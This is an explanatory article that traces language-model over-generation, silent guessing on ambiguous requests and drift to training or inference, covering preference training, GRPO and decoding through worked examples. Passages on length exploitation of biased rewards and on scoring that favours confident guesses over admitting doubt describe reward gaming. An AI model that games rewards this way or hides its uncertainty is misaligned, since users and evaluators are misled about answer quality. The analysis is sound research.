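# Whether over-generation and silent ambiguity resolution in language models originate in training or in inference

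## The three failures and what it means to find their source

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), a separate rule picks one, and the cycle repeats until the reply is complete. Chat assistants, coding tools and AI agents all run on this loop. Their users often run into three problems. The reply is longer than the question needed, it answers a slightly different question from the one they had in mind, or it starts well and then drifts off topic. Researchers disagree about whether these problems come from how developers train a model or from how people run the finished one.

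Over-generation means producing more text, content or action than the request called for. *Babbling Suppression* (2026), a study of energy use in code generation, asked ten models to write single functions in Python and Java. Many of them continued past a correct solution with explanations, usage examples, alternative versions and test cases. To measure over-generation, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) counts the tokens in a reply and sets a threshold. This method is easy to apply to any model, but it can also flag replies that are long because the user wanted a long reply.

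Silent ambiguity resolution means acting on one reading of an ambiguous request without asking or stating the assumption. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, give the example of a film database and the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget might apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. A model that picks one reading writes a working query and returns a list of films, and the user can't tell from the list that another reading existed. The problem is often an underspecified request, one that leaves out information needed to know what the user wants.

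People guess silently too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) studied dialogues in which one person builds something from another's instructions. The builders rarely asked about ambiguous wording, even when a wrong guess could mean extra work. Models given the same dialogues sometimes did ask. So a silent guess is not a mistake in itself. How much it matters depends on how much the possible readings differ and on the consequences of choosing the wrong one.

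Drift is a growing departure from the task, the facts or earlier commitments as an output or conversation gets longer. In one example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had to keep to a word limit while later messages added stylistic demands that made this harder. The model broke the limit on the second and third turns. On the fourth, a reminder of the original rules got it to comply again.

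### The stages of a model's life

Developers build a model in stages, and a failure could arise at any of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with figures that give a sense of scale.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. The resulting base model can continue a passage but has had little practice at being an assistant. All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The conversational version of Olmo 3 used about 2.2 million prompts at this stage. Next, preference optimisation makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Developers do this either through a reward model, which learns to score answers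 from preference judgements (RLHF), or directly from pairs of answers (DPO, which Olmo 3 used). The model then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, which strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts.

During training, developers save many checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given point, and they have to choose which to release. The Olmo team ranked its final candidates by average test score, checked the length of their answers, and then tried them by hand in what it calls a "vibe test".

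Inference is everything that happens when someone runs the trained model. The model reads a context made up of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and its own earlier output. Decoding then turns the model's probabilities into text and determines when to stop. Its best-known setting is temperature. At 0, decoding always picks the most likely token, and higher values add randomness.

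### What "originates in training" can mean

Every reply depends on the weights w (the numbers set by training), the context c and the decoding rule d. If F(w, c, d) is the rate of some failure, a counterfactual test of its source is to change one factor, hold the others fixed, and see whether F changes. In this sense, a failure originates in training if F(w′, c, d) differs from F(w, c, d), where w′ are the weights that some different training would have produced. The test does not measure what share of one long-winded answer came from the weights and what share from the prompt. Asking for those shares makes about as much sense as asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

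Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran a clean version of this test on a related habit. When asked for random draws, such as a number from 1 to 100, post-trained models return the same answer over and over. The researchers subtracted a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned successor, then added different amounts of the difference back to the base while keeping the prompt the same. For OLMo 2, the distance between the model's answers and the requested distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.236 with none of the update, 0.317 with all of it, and 0.410 with 125% of it. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions more tokens without instruction data did about as well as its base (0.168 against 0.203), so extra training alone does not explain the increase.

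Researchers can find out which part of training matters by swapping the parts. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained all four combinations of two base models and two sets of instruction data, using three random seeds to help separate real effects from chance. They then tested the models for 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, which suggests that the biases come more from pretraining. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is a perfect fit, grouping by base model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028, so base model gave the clearly better grouping, though still a loose one.

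These two results are compatible, even though one points to post-training and the other to pretraining, because they concern different habits and rest on different comparisons. Jang and colleagues asked what an update did to a given base, while Itzhak and colleagues asked whether the base or the data better predicts the outcome. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same point about tracing a behaviour to particular training examples, where researchers often conflate two methods that answer different questions. One method considers what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model trained again. The other works out how each example contributed to the model produced by the actual training run.

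Comparing stages also requires a checkpoint from each one, and *Represented but misread* (2026), which studied six open base models, could follow the changes step by step for only three of them. Some base models have also already been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text. Before any post-training, the Olmo 3 team trained its base model on a further 100 billion selected tokens, which deliberately included instruction data. A failure in such a model could still come partly from examples of assistants at work.

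Holding decoding fixed does not rule it out as a cause of over-generation. Eshra and colleagues always took the most likely token, so each prompt had exactly one reply, and they still found prompts that triggered extremely long output in all twelve models they tested. Random sampling therefore can't explain those replies, but the decoding rule still might, because always taking the most likely token has a reputation for producing repetition.

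### A worked example: "Who played Annie?"

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) uses the question "Who played Annie?" to illustrate ambiguity between versions of a work. Aileen Quinn played the title role in the 1982 film, Alicia Morton in the 1999 film and Quvenzhané Wallis in the 2014 film. As an invented example, suppose a model's weights give Quinn a probability of 60%, Wallis 30%, Morton 9%, and the reply "Which version?" 1%.

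Sampling at temperature T raises each of these probabilities to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 that means squaring the probabilities, and at T = 2 it means taking their square roots.

| Reply | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aileen Quinn (1982) | 100% | 78.6% | 60% | 45.0% |
| Quvenzhané Wallis (2014) | 0% | 19.6% | 30% | 31.8% |
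| Alicia Morton (1999) | 0% | 1.8% | 9% | 17.4% |
| "Which version?" | 0% | 0.02% | 1% | 5.8% |

Temperature clearly matters for which actress the user hears about. At T = 1, two people who ask the same question will get different replies slightly more than half the time. It also changes how often the model asks, from never to about one time in seventeen. But at settings between 0 and 1 the model asks at most once in a hundred tries. For it to ask one time in five, the temperature would have to go above 11. Real text would fall apart long before that, because temperature acts on every token and lifts all the nonsensical ones too. (Treating each reply as a single choice is a simplification, and a fair one when the first word or two settle which reply it will be.)

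Suppose the question stayed the same, but different post-training had given "Which version?" a probability of 67% and left the three actresses in the same proportions, at 20%, 10% and 3%. This second model would output "Which version?" every time at T = 0, 90% of the time at T = 0.5, and still 47% of the time at T = 2. With the first model, changing the context can also prevent the silent guess, because "Who played Annie in the 2014 film?" needs no clarification. It is therefore true both that the guess comes from the weights, when the first model is compared with the second, and that it comes from the wording, when the original question is compared with the clearer one.

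Real probabilities can be far more lopsided than the invented ones. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for random draws, the gap in log probability between its two most likely options exceeded 14 nats on some targets. A gap of 14 nats corresponds to odds of about 1.2 million to one, while a 70/30 split needs a gap of only 0.85. Temperature divides the gap, so reducing it from 14 to 0.85 would take a temperature near 17, and the developer's interface allows at most 2. Those measurements came from random draws, not clarifying questions, so experiments have to determine how unlikely training makes "Which version?" in a real model.

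### The cause of a failure and the place to suppress it

A setting that stops a failure may have done little to cause it. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models that work through a problem at length before answering and sometimes get stuck repeating a passage, which is a clear form of over-generation. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its attempts at competition mathematics when it always took the likeliest token. Its teacher looped in 4% with the same decoding, so the gap must come from what the small model failed to learn. Raising the temperature stopped most of the looping, but the small model's solutions were still much longer than its teacher's, and the researchers call temperature a stopgap.

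Strictly, decoding also passes the counterfactual test here, since changing it changed the looping. We can still distinguish it from the learning errors because changing decoding removed the loops but not the excess length that came with the same errors.

Biderman and colleagues object to this kind of patching in general, which they call "fix it in post". When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company added words such as "female" to users' prompts without telling them. The pictures became more varied, but the association stayed in the weights. The objection is a good one if the aim is to understand models or build better ones, but it has less force for an engineer who needs shorter code now. *Babbling Suppression* stops the model once it has produced a valid solution, which saves energy without reducing accuracy. An engineer can use this method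 without knowing why the model would have kept going.

Training can also help with a failure that originates at inference. If the user never mentions a year, training can't supply the one they meant, but it can teach the model to ask.

### The rival answers

The argument for pretraining is that a base model has already learned how people usually write and what they usually mean, and later training mostly brings this out. Itzhak and colleagues' results on bias fit this view. If it is right, changing the base model should affect the three failures more than changing the post-training data does.

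Others hold post-training responsible. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) links the habit of picking one candidate without asking to training that favours quick, proactive answers, and Su and Cardie suspect that human judges in preference training reward direct answers over admissions of doubt. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) makes a similar argument about models' habit of writing "not X but Y". It argues that preference training is probably decisive, that web text contributes, and that decoding only amplifies the habit, though it concedes that nobody has yet measured web text's contribution.

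Evaluation incentives are easy to overlook because they affect which model a team keeps, not how it is trained. When Ettinger and colleagues limited how much longer the preferred answers in their data could be than the rejected ones, the model became more concise but scored lower on mathematics tests at that stage. The team kept the shorter model because its own testers preferred it, and after reinforcement learning it was also the stronger model. A team that chose only by the scores at that stage would have kept the wordier one.

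Some people attribute these failures to decoding, and their best evidence is that models loop at low temperature. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) argues against this view. It tested three other sampling settings on a post-trained Qwen3 model whose replies were too alike, and none made the replies more varied than the baseline did. But all three settings sampled more narrowly than the baseline, so this result was almost inevitable, and the experiment doesn't show what wider sampling would do.

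Another view is that the fault lies in what the user left out. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many different intentions end up as the same few words. The missing information is not in the context, so a larger model can only get better at guessing what the average user would want. This is hard to dispute for "Who played Annie?", but it explains only why the model cannot know what the user means, not why it answers without saying so. The paper attributes that omission to post-training, arguing that guessing is a rational strategy for a model whose training rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies.

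The last answer is that the factors work together. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that performance fell by 39% on average when instructions were spread over several turns instead of given all at once. Models that went wrong did not recover. On this account, the user leaves something unspecified, the model's weights make it likely to guess, and the guess persists because the model's earlier output is part of what it reads next. An interaction also makes experiments harder to interpret, since the effect of one factor depends on the others. In the Annie example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes how often the model asks by one percentage point for the first model and by 23 for the second.

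## What theory predicts about guessing, length and drift

Each of these rival answers is partly a claim about incentives or limits, which arithmetic can check. If a test rewards guessing more than asking, or a training rule rewards long answers more than short ones, models that do well by it should guess more or write more. Such arguments show the direction of a pressure but rarely its size.

### Why a guess outscores "I don't know"

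Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with 30% confidence in its best answer has an expected score of 0.3 points if it answers and 0 if it declines. Even at 1% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.01 points. Some answer to each question earns the point, so whatever probabilities the model assigns, at least one answer has an expected score above zero. Declining always scores zero, so some answer always has a higher expected score than declining.

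Their remedy is to deduct t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold that the test states in its instructions. A model with confidence p then expects p − (1−p) × t/(1−t) points from answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the model should answer when its confidence is above the threshold and decline when it is below. At 30% confidence the scores are:

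| Threshold t | Points lost for an error | Expected score of a guess | Expected score of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | 0 |

(The paper prints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allows partial credit, but an honest refusal may still score lower under its rubric than a passable answer with invented facts.

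Suppose two models are identical, except that one guesses when unsure and the other admits it. If answers are marked only right or wrong, the guesser scores higher, so a team that picks its release by score will keep the guesser. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code often uses the same kind of mark as its reward, and in those cases training adjusts the weights to favor guessing.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors start in pretraining, and that the marking explains why they survive post-training. Some facts follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, and a base model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen once is a standard estimate of how much probability belongs to facts never seen. They also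 reprint multiple-choice results for GPT-4 in which the model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. That suggests the base model already had a usable signal of when it was likely to be wrong.

### From unknown facts to ambiguous requests

Kalai and colleagues explicitly leave ambiguity out of their theory. Their example is a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. That answer doesn't fit their definition of an error, which depends only on the prompt and the reply, because neither shows that the user meant land lines. Applying their argument to silent ambiguity resolution therefore requires several more assumptions.

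The test must have one intended reading that the request does not reveal. The model's confidence then has to reflect both whether it has chosen that reading and whether its answer is correct. A model that can answer correctly about all three Annies may still have only a 60% chance of choosing the one the examiner had in mind. If the examiner accepts any sensible reading, the incentive to choose silently is even stronger, because a silent choice earns full marks.

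The argument also assumes that a clarifying question scores zero and ends the exchange. This holds for most single-turn tests, and Kalai and colleagues mention requests for clarification among the replies that get no credit, but it doesn't hold when a simulated user replies. The argument further assumes that the answer can't cover both readings. This is reasonable when the test requires one number or one database query, but in a chat the model could name all three actresses.

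Even if all this is right, the argument explains guessing better than it explains the failure to state an assumption. A lenient examiner gives the same mark to "Aileen Quinn" and to "Aileen Quinn, if you mean the 1982 film", so the marking neither rewards nor penalizes stating the assumption. The omission must have another cause, perhaps a strict answer format or the preference for direct answers that Su and Cardie suspect in human judges.

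The remedy does not fit ambiguous requests well either. With t = 0.5, a model that is 60% sure which reading the user meant expects 0.2 points from guessing and 0 from asking, so it should guess. But a test that scores "Which version?" at zero, the same as "I don't know", undervalues the question, because asking usually leads to a right answer one turn later instead of ending the exchange. To fix this, the test would have to supply the user's reply and score the model's response to it.

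### When several next tokens are plausible

Another possibility is that base models are bad at representing several options at once. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) argue in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that a next-token distribution is harder to learn the more it spreads over different tokens. They call this spread "ambiguity", which differs from a request having several readings. "Name a city" is a clear request with many plausible next tokens, and an ambiguous request can have one overwhelmingly likely reply.

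In the toy model, a context is followed by any of k equally likely tokens. The number of such contexts that the model's final layer can store is proportional to 1/k, so a context with four possible continuations takes about four times the capacity of a context with one. Learning is also slower at first, because each continuation appears less often. Each training example shows only one of the continuations, so the estimates keep fluctuating, and in the toy model this noise leaves an error that longer training does not remove. The error is zero for k = 1 and approaches a quarter as k grows, measured in KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ).

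Zucchet and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models when they compared OLMo-2 1B with OLMo-2 13B, both before post-training. The two models differed more in contexts where the larger one spread its probability more widely. They acknowledge that the larger model is an imperfect stand-in for the truth. They also found the effect less clear-cut in real text than in synthetic data, because real contexts share structure that a model can exploit.

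This limits pretraining, but it explains little about silent guesses. The effect should be small in the Annie example, where the probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% are equivalent to a spread over about 2.5 equally likely options, which is very little for a model whose internal vectors have thousands of dimensions. The limit also makes predictions too spread out, while a model that guesses silently has usually put too much probability on a single reply. When Zucchet and colleagues trained small models on data with known probabilities, the models put too much probability on tokens that never occurred. The narrowing that Jang and colleagues measured after post-training must have a different cause.

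### How preference training turns a tilt towards length into longer answers

The standard objective in RLHF is to raise the reward while staying close to a reference model, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. A setting β fixes how expensive it is to move away. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the solution, which gives each answer y the probability

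π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the answer, r(y) is the reward, and Z rescales everything to add up to 1.

The exponential magnifies small biases in the reward. If the reward accidentally includes a bonus of 0.001 per token and β = 0.1, the bonus multiplies the odds of an answer over an equally good one 100 tokens shorter by exp(0.001 × 100 / 0.1), or about 2.7. With β = 0.05, the factor is 7.4. Raheja and Pochhi accordingly attribute length exploitation to a biased reward combined with too weak a pull towards the reference model.

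DPO uses the same formula in reverse. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and in a comparison between two answers to the same prompt the Z terms cancel. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model. It trains the model to widen the margin

Δ = β × (sum of log ratios over the preferred answer − sum of log ratios over the rejected answer)

where each log ratio compares the current model's probability for one token with the reference model's. The loss is −log σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A wider margin means a lower loss.

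Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, point out that the number of tokens matters because these are sums. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training has raised the log probability of every token in both by 0.02. The model has learned nothing about which answer is better, but with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.1 × (4 − 2) = 0.2, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.598. If the preferred answer were the shorter one, the same change would raise the loss to 0.798.

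The simplest way for a model to collect this margin is to stop later. As a rough sketch, suppose that after each token the model continues with probability q and otherwise stops, and that the two answers differ only in length. The margin is then

Δ = β × (preferred length − rejected length) × log(q/q_ref)

where q_ref is the reference model's probability of continuing. Whenever the preferred answer is longer, a higher q lowers the loss. Whenever it is shorter, a lower q does. In balanced data these pushes cancel out, but if preferred answers are longer on average, q goes up.

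The tilt in real data can be slight. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a well-known set of dialogues from Anthropic, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. But length is very sensitive to q. The average length in the sketch is 1/(1 − q), so it doubles from 76 tokens to 152 when q rises only from 98.7% to 99.3%. That makes it less surprising that the paper's DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

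Lu and colleagues make the stronger claim that pairs with a longer preferred answer also dominate the training updates. Their equations only partly support this. The size of an update is σ(−Δ) multiplied by a sum over tokens. A long preferred answer adds more terms to the sum, but an inflated margin shrinks σ(−Δ). In the example above, σ(−Δ) is 0.45 instead of 0.5, a small reduction compared with the doubling in tokens. Later in training, when margins are larger, the reduction could outweigh the extra tokens. The derivation shows that DPO passes a bias in the data on to the model, but not that DPO would create one from balanced data.

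Researchers have proposed several ways to take the token count out of the margin:

- *Averaging.* *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small model, replaces the sum with the mean log ratio per token. It uses β = 5, since averages are much smaller numbers than sums.
- *Sampling.* Lu and colleagues compare an equal number of randomly chosen tokens from each answer, because averaging smooths away the differences between tokens.
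- *A charge for length.* Park and colleagues subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each token. In the DPO loss this becomes a head start for pairs in which the longer answer won, so training has less to gain from widening the margin further.

None of these alters the judges' preferences. If they preferred an answer because it included an extra example, a model trained on per-token averages can still learn to include extra examples.

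### Dividing by length in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't use human preferences, so people's liking for thorough answers can't explain why replies get longer during this training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a cause in the formula for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular training method.

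GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also divides each answer's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in that answer.

If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets a penalty of 0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens and 0.001 when it has 1,000. This includes the token that ends the answer, so training discourages stopping at token 100 ten times as strongly as stopping at token 1,000, which favors longer wrong answers.

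The effect is reversed for correct answers. An advantage of +1 gives each token 0.01 in the short answer and 0.001 in the long one, which favours short answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives both effects. Whether replies get longer overall therefore depends on how often the model is wrong, and the pressure towards longer replies should be strongest on questions too hard for it.

Dividing by the standard deviation also affects how much each question counts. In a group of eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.33 with one correct and 0.5 with four correct, so the harder question counts about one and a half times as much. A very easy question, with seven of eight correct, gets the same boost, so the division doesn't favour length by itself. But *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that replies in its training runs grew faster with the division than without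 it, and attributes the early growth entirely to the updates that make wrong answers less likely.

Liu, Chen and colleagues call their fix Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". It drops both divisions and uses a constant instead. This gives the ordinary gradient of the expected reward, under which longer answers have no advantage unless they are correct more often.

They also found the division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method whose published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that it came from pretraining code. Pretraining packs text into passages of a fixed length, so dividing by length there only changes the scale. In reinforcement learning the lengths vary, so the same division introduces a bias. If they are right, some over-generation comes from a programming habit carried over from pretraining.

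*Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning with a trillion-parameter model, gives almost the opposite explanation. It attributes the steady growth in the length of its model's replies to a loss that weights every token equally, because longer sequences then receive more total credit. But longer sequences also receive more total penalty when they are wrong. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets ten times the penalty of a wrong answer of 100. Equal weighting alone therefore doesn't explain why replies grow. Either longer answers are correct more often, or something else in the training favors them.

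Longer answers may well be correct more often in mathematics, where writing out the steps helps. Replies also grew with the reward in the Dr. GRPO experiments, though no longer as wildly. Some of the growth in reasoning models is therefore useful work rather than over-generation.

### Compounding errors and the length of a task

More text also means more chances to go wrong. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets t steps in a row right with probability p^t. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and taking logarithms gives the number of steps at which success falls to s:

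horizon = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to show how much small improvements matter. For an even chance of success (s = 0.5), a model with p = 0.99 can manage 69 steps, and a model with p = 0.999 can manage 693. A difference of less than one percentage point on a short test becomes a tenfold difference in task length. For a 90% chance of success, the same models can manage only about 11 and 106 steps.

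In this account, training determines p and the request determines the number of steps, so both contribute to the failure. But the account doesn't predict drift. If p is constant, step 500 is no more likely to go wrong than step 1, and unrelated errors would be spread evenly through the output. For the output to move steadily further from the task, either p has to fall or one mistake has to lead to others.

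### Exposure bias

In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a model predicts each token from the text that precedes it in the training example. At inference, it predicts what follows its own output. If that output contains a mistake, the model is in a situation that its training rarely covered, which is a reason to expect more mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch between training and inference exposure bias. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) credits the formal account to work by Samy Bengio and others in 2015.

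Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps while its context is clean and on 5% of steps once the context contains a mistake. Over 100 steps it makes about 2.5 errors on average, compared with 1 for a model that stays at 1% throughout. Both models have the same 37% chance of finishing without any error, because both make their first mistake at the same rate, so the horizon formula gives them identical scores. A test that only records whether the whole output was correct therefore can't detect exposure bias. To detect it, a test has to examine what happens after the first mistake.

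Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, turns the idea into a bound. Each task allows a certain amount of error, and every slip uses some of it up. A token that would have been acceptable in a clean output may exceed the limit in one that has already drifted, so the chance of failure at each step is the ordinary error rate plus an extra amount caused by earlier drift. Majumdar argues that the extra amount is larger when distant parts of the output constrain each other. A missing bracket in code usually does local damage, whereas a bad choice early in a poem can affect every line. The bound assumes that errors add up and that later text never repairs them, so much of the predicted decline follows directly from these assumptions.

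Exposure bias depends on both training and inference. Training on correct text leaves a model unprepared to continue from its own mistakes, and this matters once its output contains some. The theory therefore predicts that replacing the mistakes in the context with correct text should help, even with the same weights, and Sinha and colleagues found fewer later errors when they did this. It also predicts that training the model on its own output should help. Reinforcement learning already does this by sampling answers from the model, so models trained heavily with it should suffer less from exposure bias than models that have only imitated examples.

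Kalai and colleagues are sceptical of explanations based on word-by-word generation. Their bound on errors applies to any model that fits the distribution of text, whatever order it produces the words in, and they note that human speakers also produce one word at a time. This is a good reason not to blame exposure bias for a wrong birthday in the first sentence of a reply. It has less bearing on drift, because the bound applies to the total error rate and doesn't show whether errors become more frequent towards the end.

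### Objections to constant, independent errors

Sinha and colleagues present the horizon formula as an illustration and list its assumptions: every step has the same chance of success, the steps are independent, and the model never corrects itself. Arbuzov and colleagues dispute all three assumptions.

They argue that most tokens are easy to predict, such as the word after "in the United". They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended much on distant context, and they propose that a long output's success depends on these key tokens. If every token has a 1% chance of error, an output of 1,000 tokens has a 0.004% chance of containing no error. If only 90 key tokens carry that risk and the rest are always correct, the chance is 40%. If the number of key tokens stays at 20 however long the output gets, the chance is 82%.

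Arbuzov and colleagues prefer the more hopeful version, in which the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text or stops growing. The 9% figure doesn't support this, because a fixed share of the text grows as fast as the text. Success would still decay exponentially, only about eleven times more slowly. They admit that nobody has measured the number of key tokens and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and they describe their framework as a synthesis of other people's evidence, not a derivation.

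Their point about independence is stronger. After a mistake on a key token, the model writes sentences consistent with that mistake, so errors cluster. For the same average number of errors, more outputs are entirely correct than if errors were independent, but those that fail contain more errors. Silent ambiguity resolution can work like this. If a model takes "Annie" to mean the 2014 film, it may write five accurate paragraphs about Quvenzhané Wallis that are useless to a user who meant the 1982 film. Counting each sentence as a separate error would be misleading because the model made only one wrong decision.

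If a model can correct itself, its chance of being on course at a given step levels off as the output gets longer, instead of decaying to zero. Suppose a model goes off course on 1% of steps and, once off course, recovers on 10% of steps. In the long run it is on course 10/11 of the time, or about 91%. Whether long outputs must fail therefore depends on the recovery rate as much as on the error rate, and the horizon formula sets the recovery rate to zero.

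### Information that is not in the context

All the pressures so far are ones that better training could in principle remove. Liu, Zhu and colleagues rest their argument about missing information on a limit that training can't remove. They split a reply into two tasks, working out what the user intends and then doing it:

P(reply | context) = sum over intentions of P(reply | intention) × P(intention | context)

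Training can keep improving the first factor, the ability to do a clearly stated task, but the second factor can't improve beyond what the user's words reveal. Majumdar proves a general version of this limit using the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a message can't add information about its source.

Suppose that 60% of the people who ask "Who played Annie?" mean the 1982 film, 30% the 2014 film and 10% the 1999 film. A model that always answers immediately with one name can satisfy at most 60% of them, by naming Aileen Quinn every time. A model that chose its answers in proportion to what people mean would satisfy only 46% (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). More data and parameters can bring a model closer to 60% but not above it.

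However, a model can change its own context by asking a question. If it asks "Which version?", the answer supplies the missing detail, about 1.3 bits of information in this example, and raises the limit to 100%. Majumdar's theorem allows for this because any relevant addition to the context raises the limit, and Majumdar gives clarifying an ambiguous coding task as an example. Liu, Zhu and colleagues state their result for a model with frozen weights and the context it already has, so it doesn't rule out training a model to ask.

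The model should ask if a better answer is worth the user's time and annoyance. Let a correct answer be worth 1, and let c be the value the user loses in time and annoyance when asked a question. Asking is then worth 1 − c and guessing is worth 0.6, so the model should ask if c is below 0.4. If 95% of people meant the 1982 film, it should ask only if c is below 0.05. Liu, Zhu and colleagues believe c is usually high, because people expect an immediate answer even if it is provisional. They would rather supply the missing information from the user's history, using a second model that rewrites the request before it reaches the assistant.

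The model can also answer and state its assumption. The 60% of users who meant the 1982 film get what they wanted plus a few extra words, and the other 40% have to send a correction. If a correction takes about as much effort as answering a question, a stated guess is worth 1 − 0.4c (ignoring the few extra words), which is better than asking. This reasoning fails when a wrong guess does damage before anyone can correct it, for instance when an agent deletes the wrong files. For ordinary questions, it is a strong argument against guessing silently, and no limit on information prevents the model from stating its assumption.

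### What theory alone cannot settle

Each of these arguments needs a quantity that has to be measured. For the marking argument, it is how far developers select or train models on right-or-wrong scores; for the DPO derivation, how skewed the preference data is; for the GRPO derivation, the share of wrong answers; and for the case for asking, how much of a burden a question really is. Without these measurements, theory can show that a pressure exists but not whether it accounts for most of a failure or almost none of it.

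Guessing is the best policy under right-or-wrong marking, but proving this also doesn't show that training leads models to guess. A model may fall short of the best policy, or it may have learned to guess elsewhere. People who answer questions in forums seldom ask what the questioner meant, so a base model could have learned to guess from their answers before anybody marked its own.

Several causes can also produce the same symptom, so removing one may leave the symptom in place. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes DPO models that Park and colleagues trained with an explicit penalty on length. The answers got shorter, but in 11 of the 12 settings with a penalty, length still explained between 19% and 37% of the variation in DPO's implicit reward for the models' own answers. A derivation that starts from the lengths in the training data doesn't predict this, because it implies little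 about answers unlike those in the data.

The explanations predict different experimental results. If right-or-wrong marking causes silent guesses, giving credit for useful questions should make a model ask more, even with the same base model and prompts. If summing over tokens makes DPO models wordy, averaging instead should shorten their answers when they are trained on the same preference data. If exposure bias causes drift, correcting the earlier turns of a conversation should improve the later ones without any change to the weights. If the problem is missing information, supplying it in one added sentence should help more than moving to a larger model.

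## Experiments on training: why models answer ambiguous requests without asking

Researchers can find out where in training a model stops asking clarifying questions by giving the same conversations to checkpoints from different stages and counting the questions each one asks. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the results do not describe current assistants.

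### Preference training and the timing of questions

The researchers took 100 online conversations in which crowdworkers, after some training, gave emotional support to someone with a problem. At each of the supporter's turns, a model read the conversation so far and wrote its own reply. GPT-4 then checked the human's reply and the model's for a clarifying question, a follow-up question, or an acknowledgement such as "I see". The researchers compared how often the human and the model used each of these, and used Cohen's kappa to measure how well they agreed on when to use them. Kappa is 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict and 100 when they always agree.

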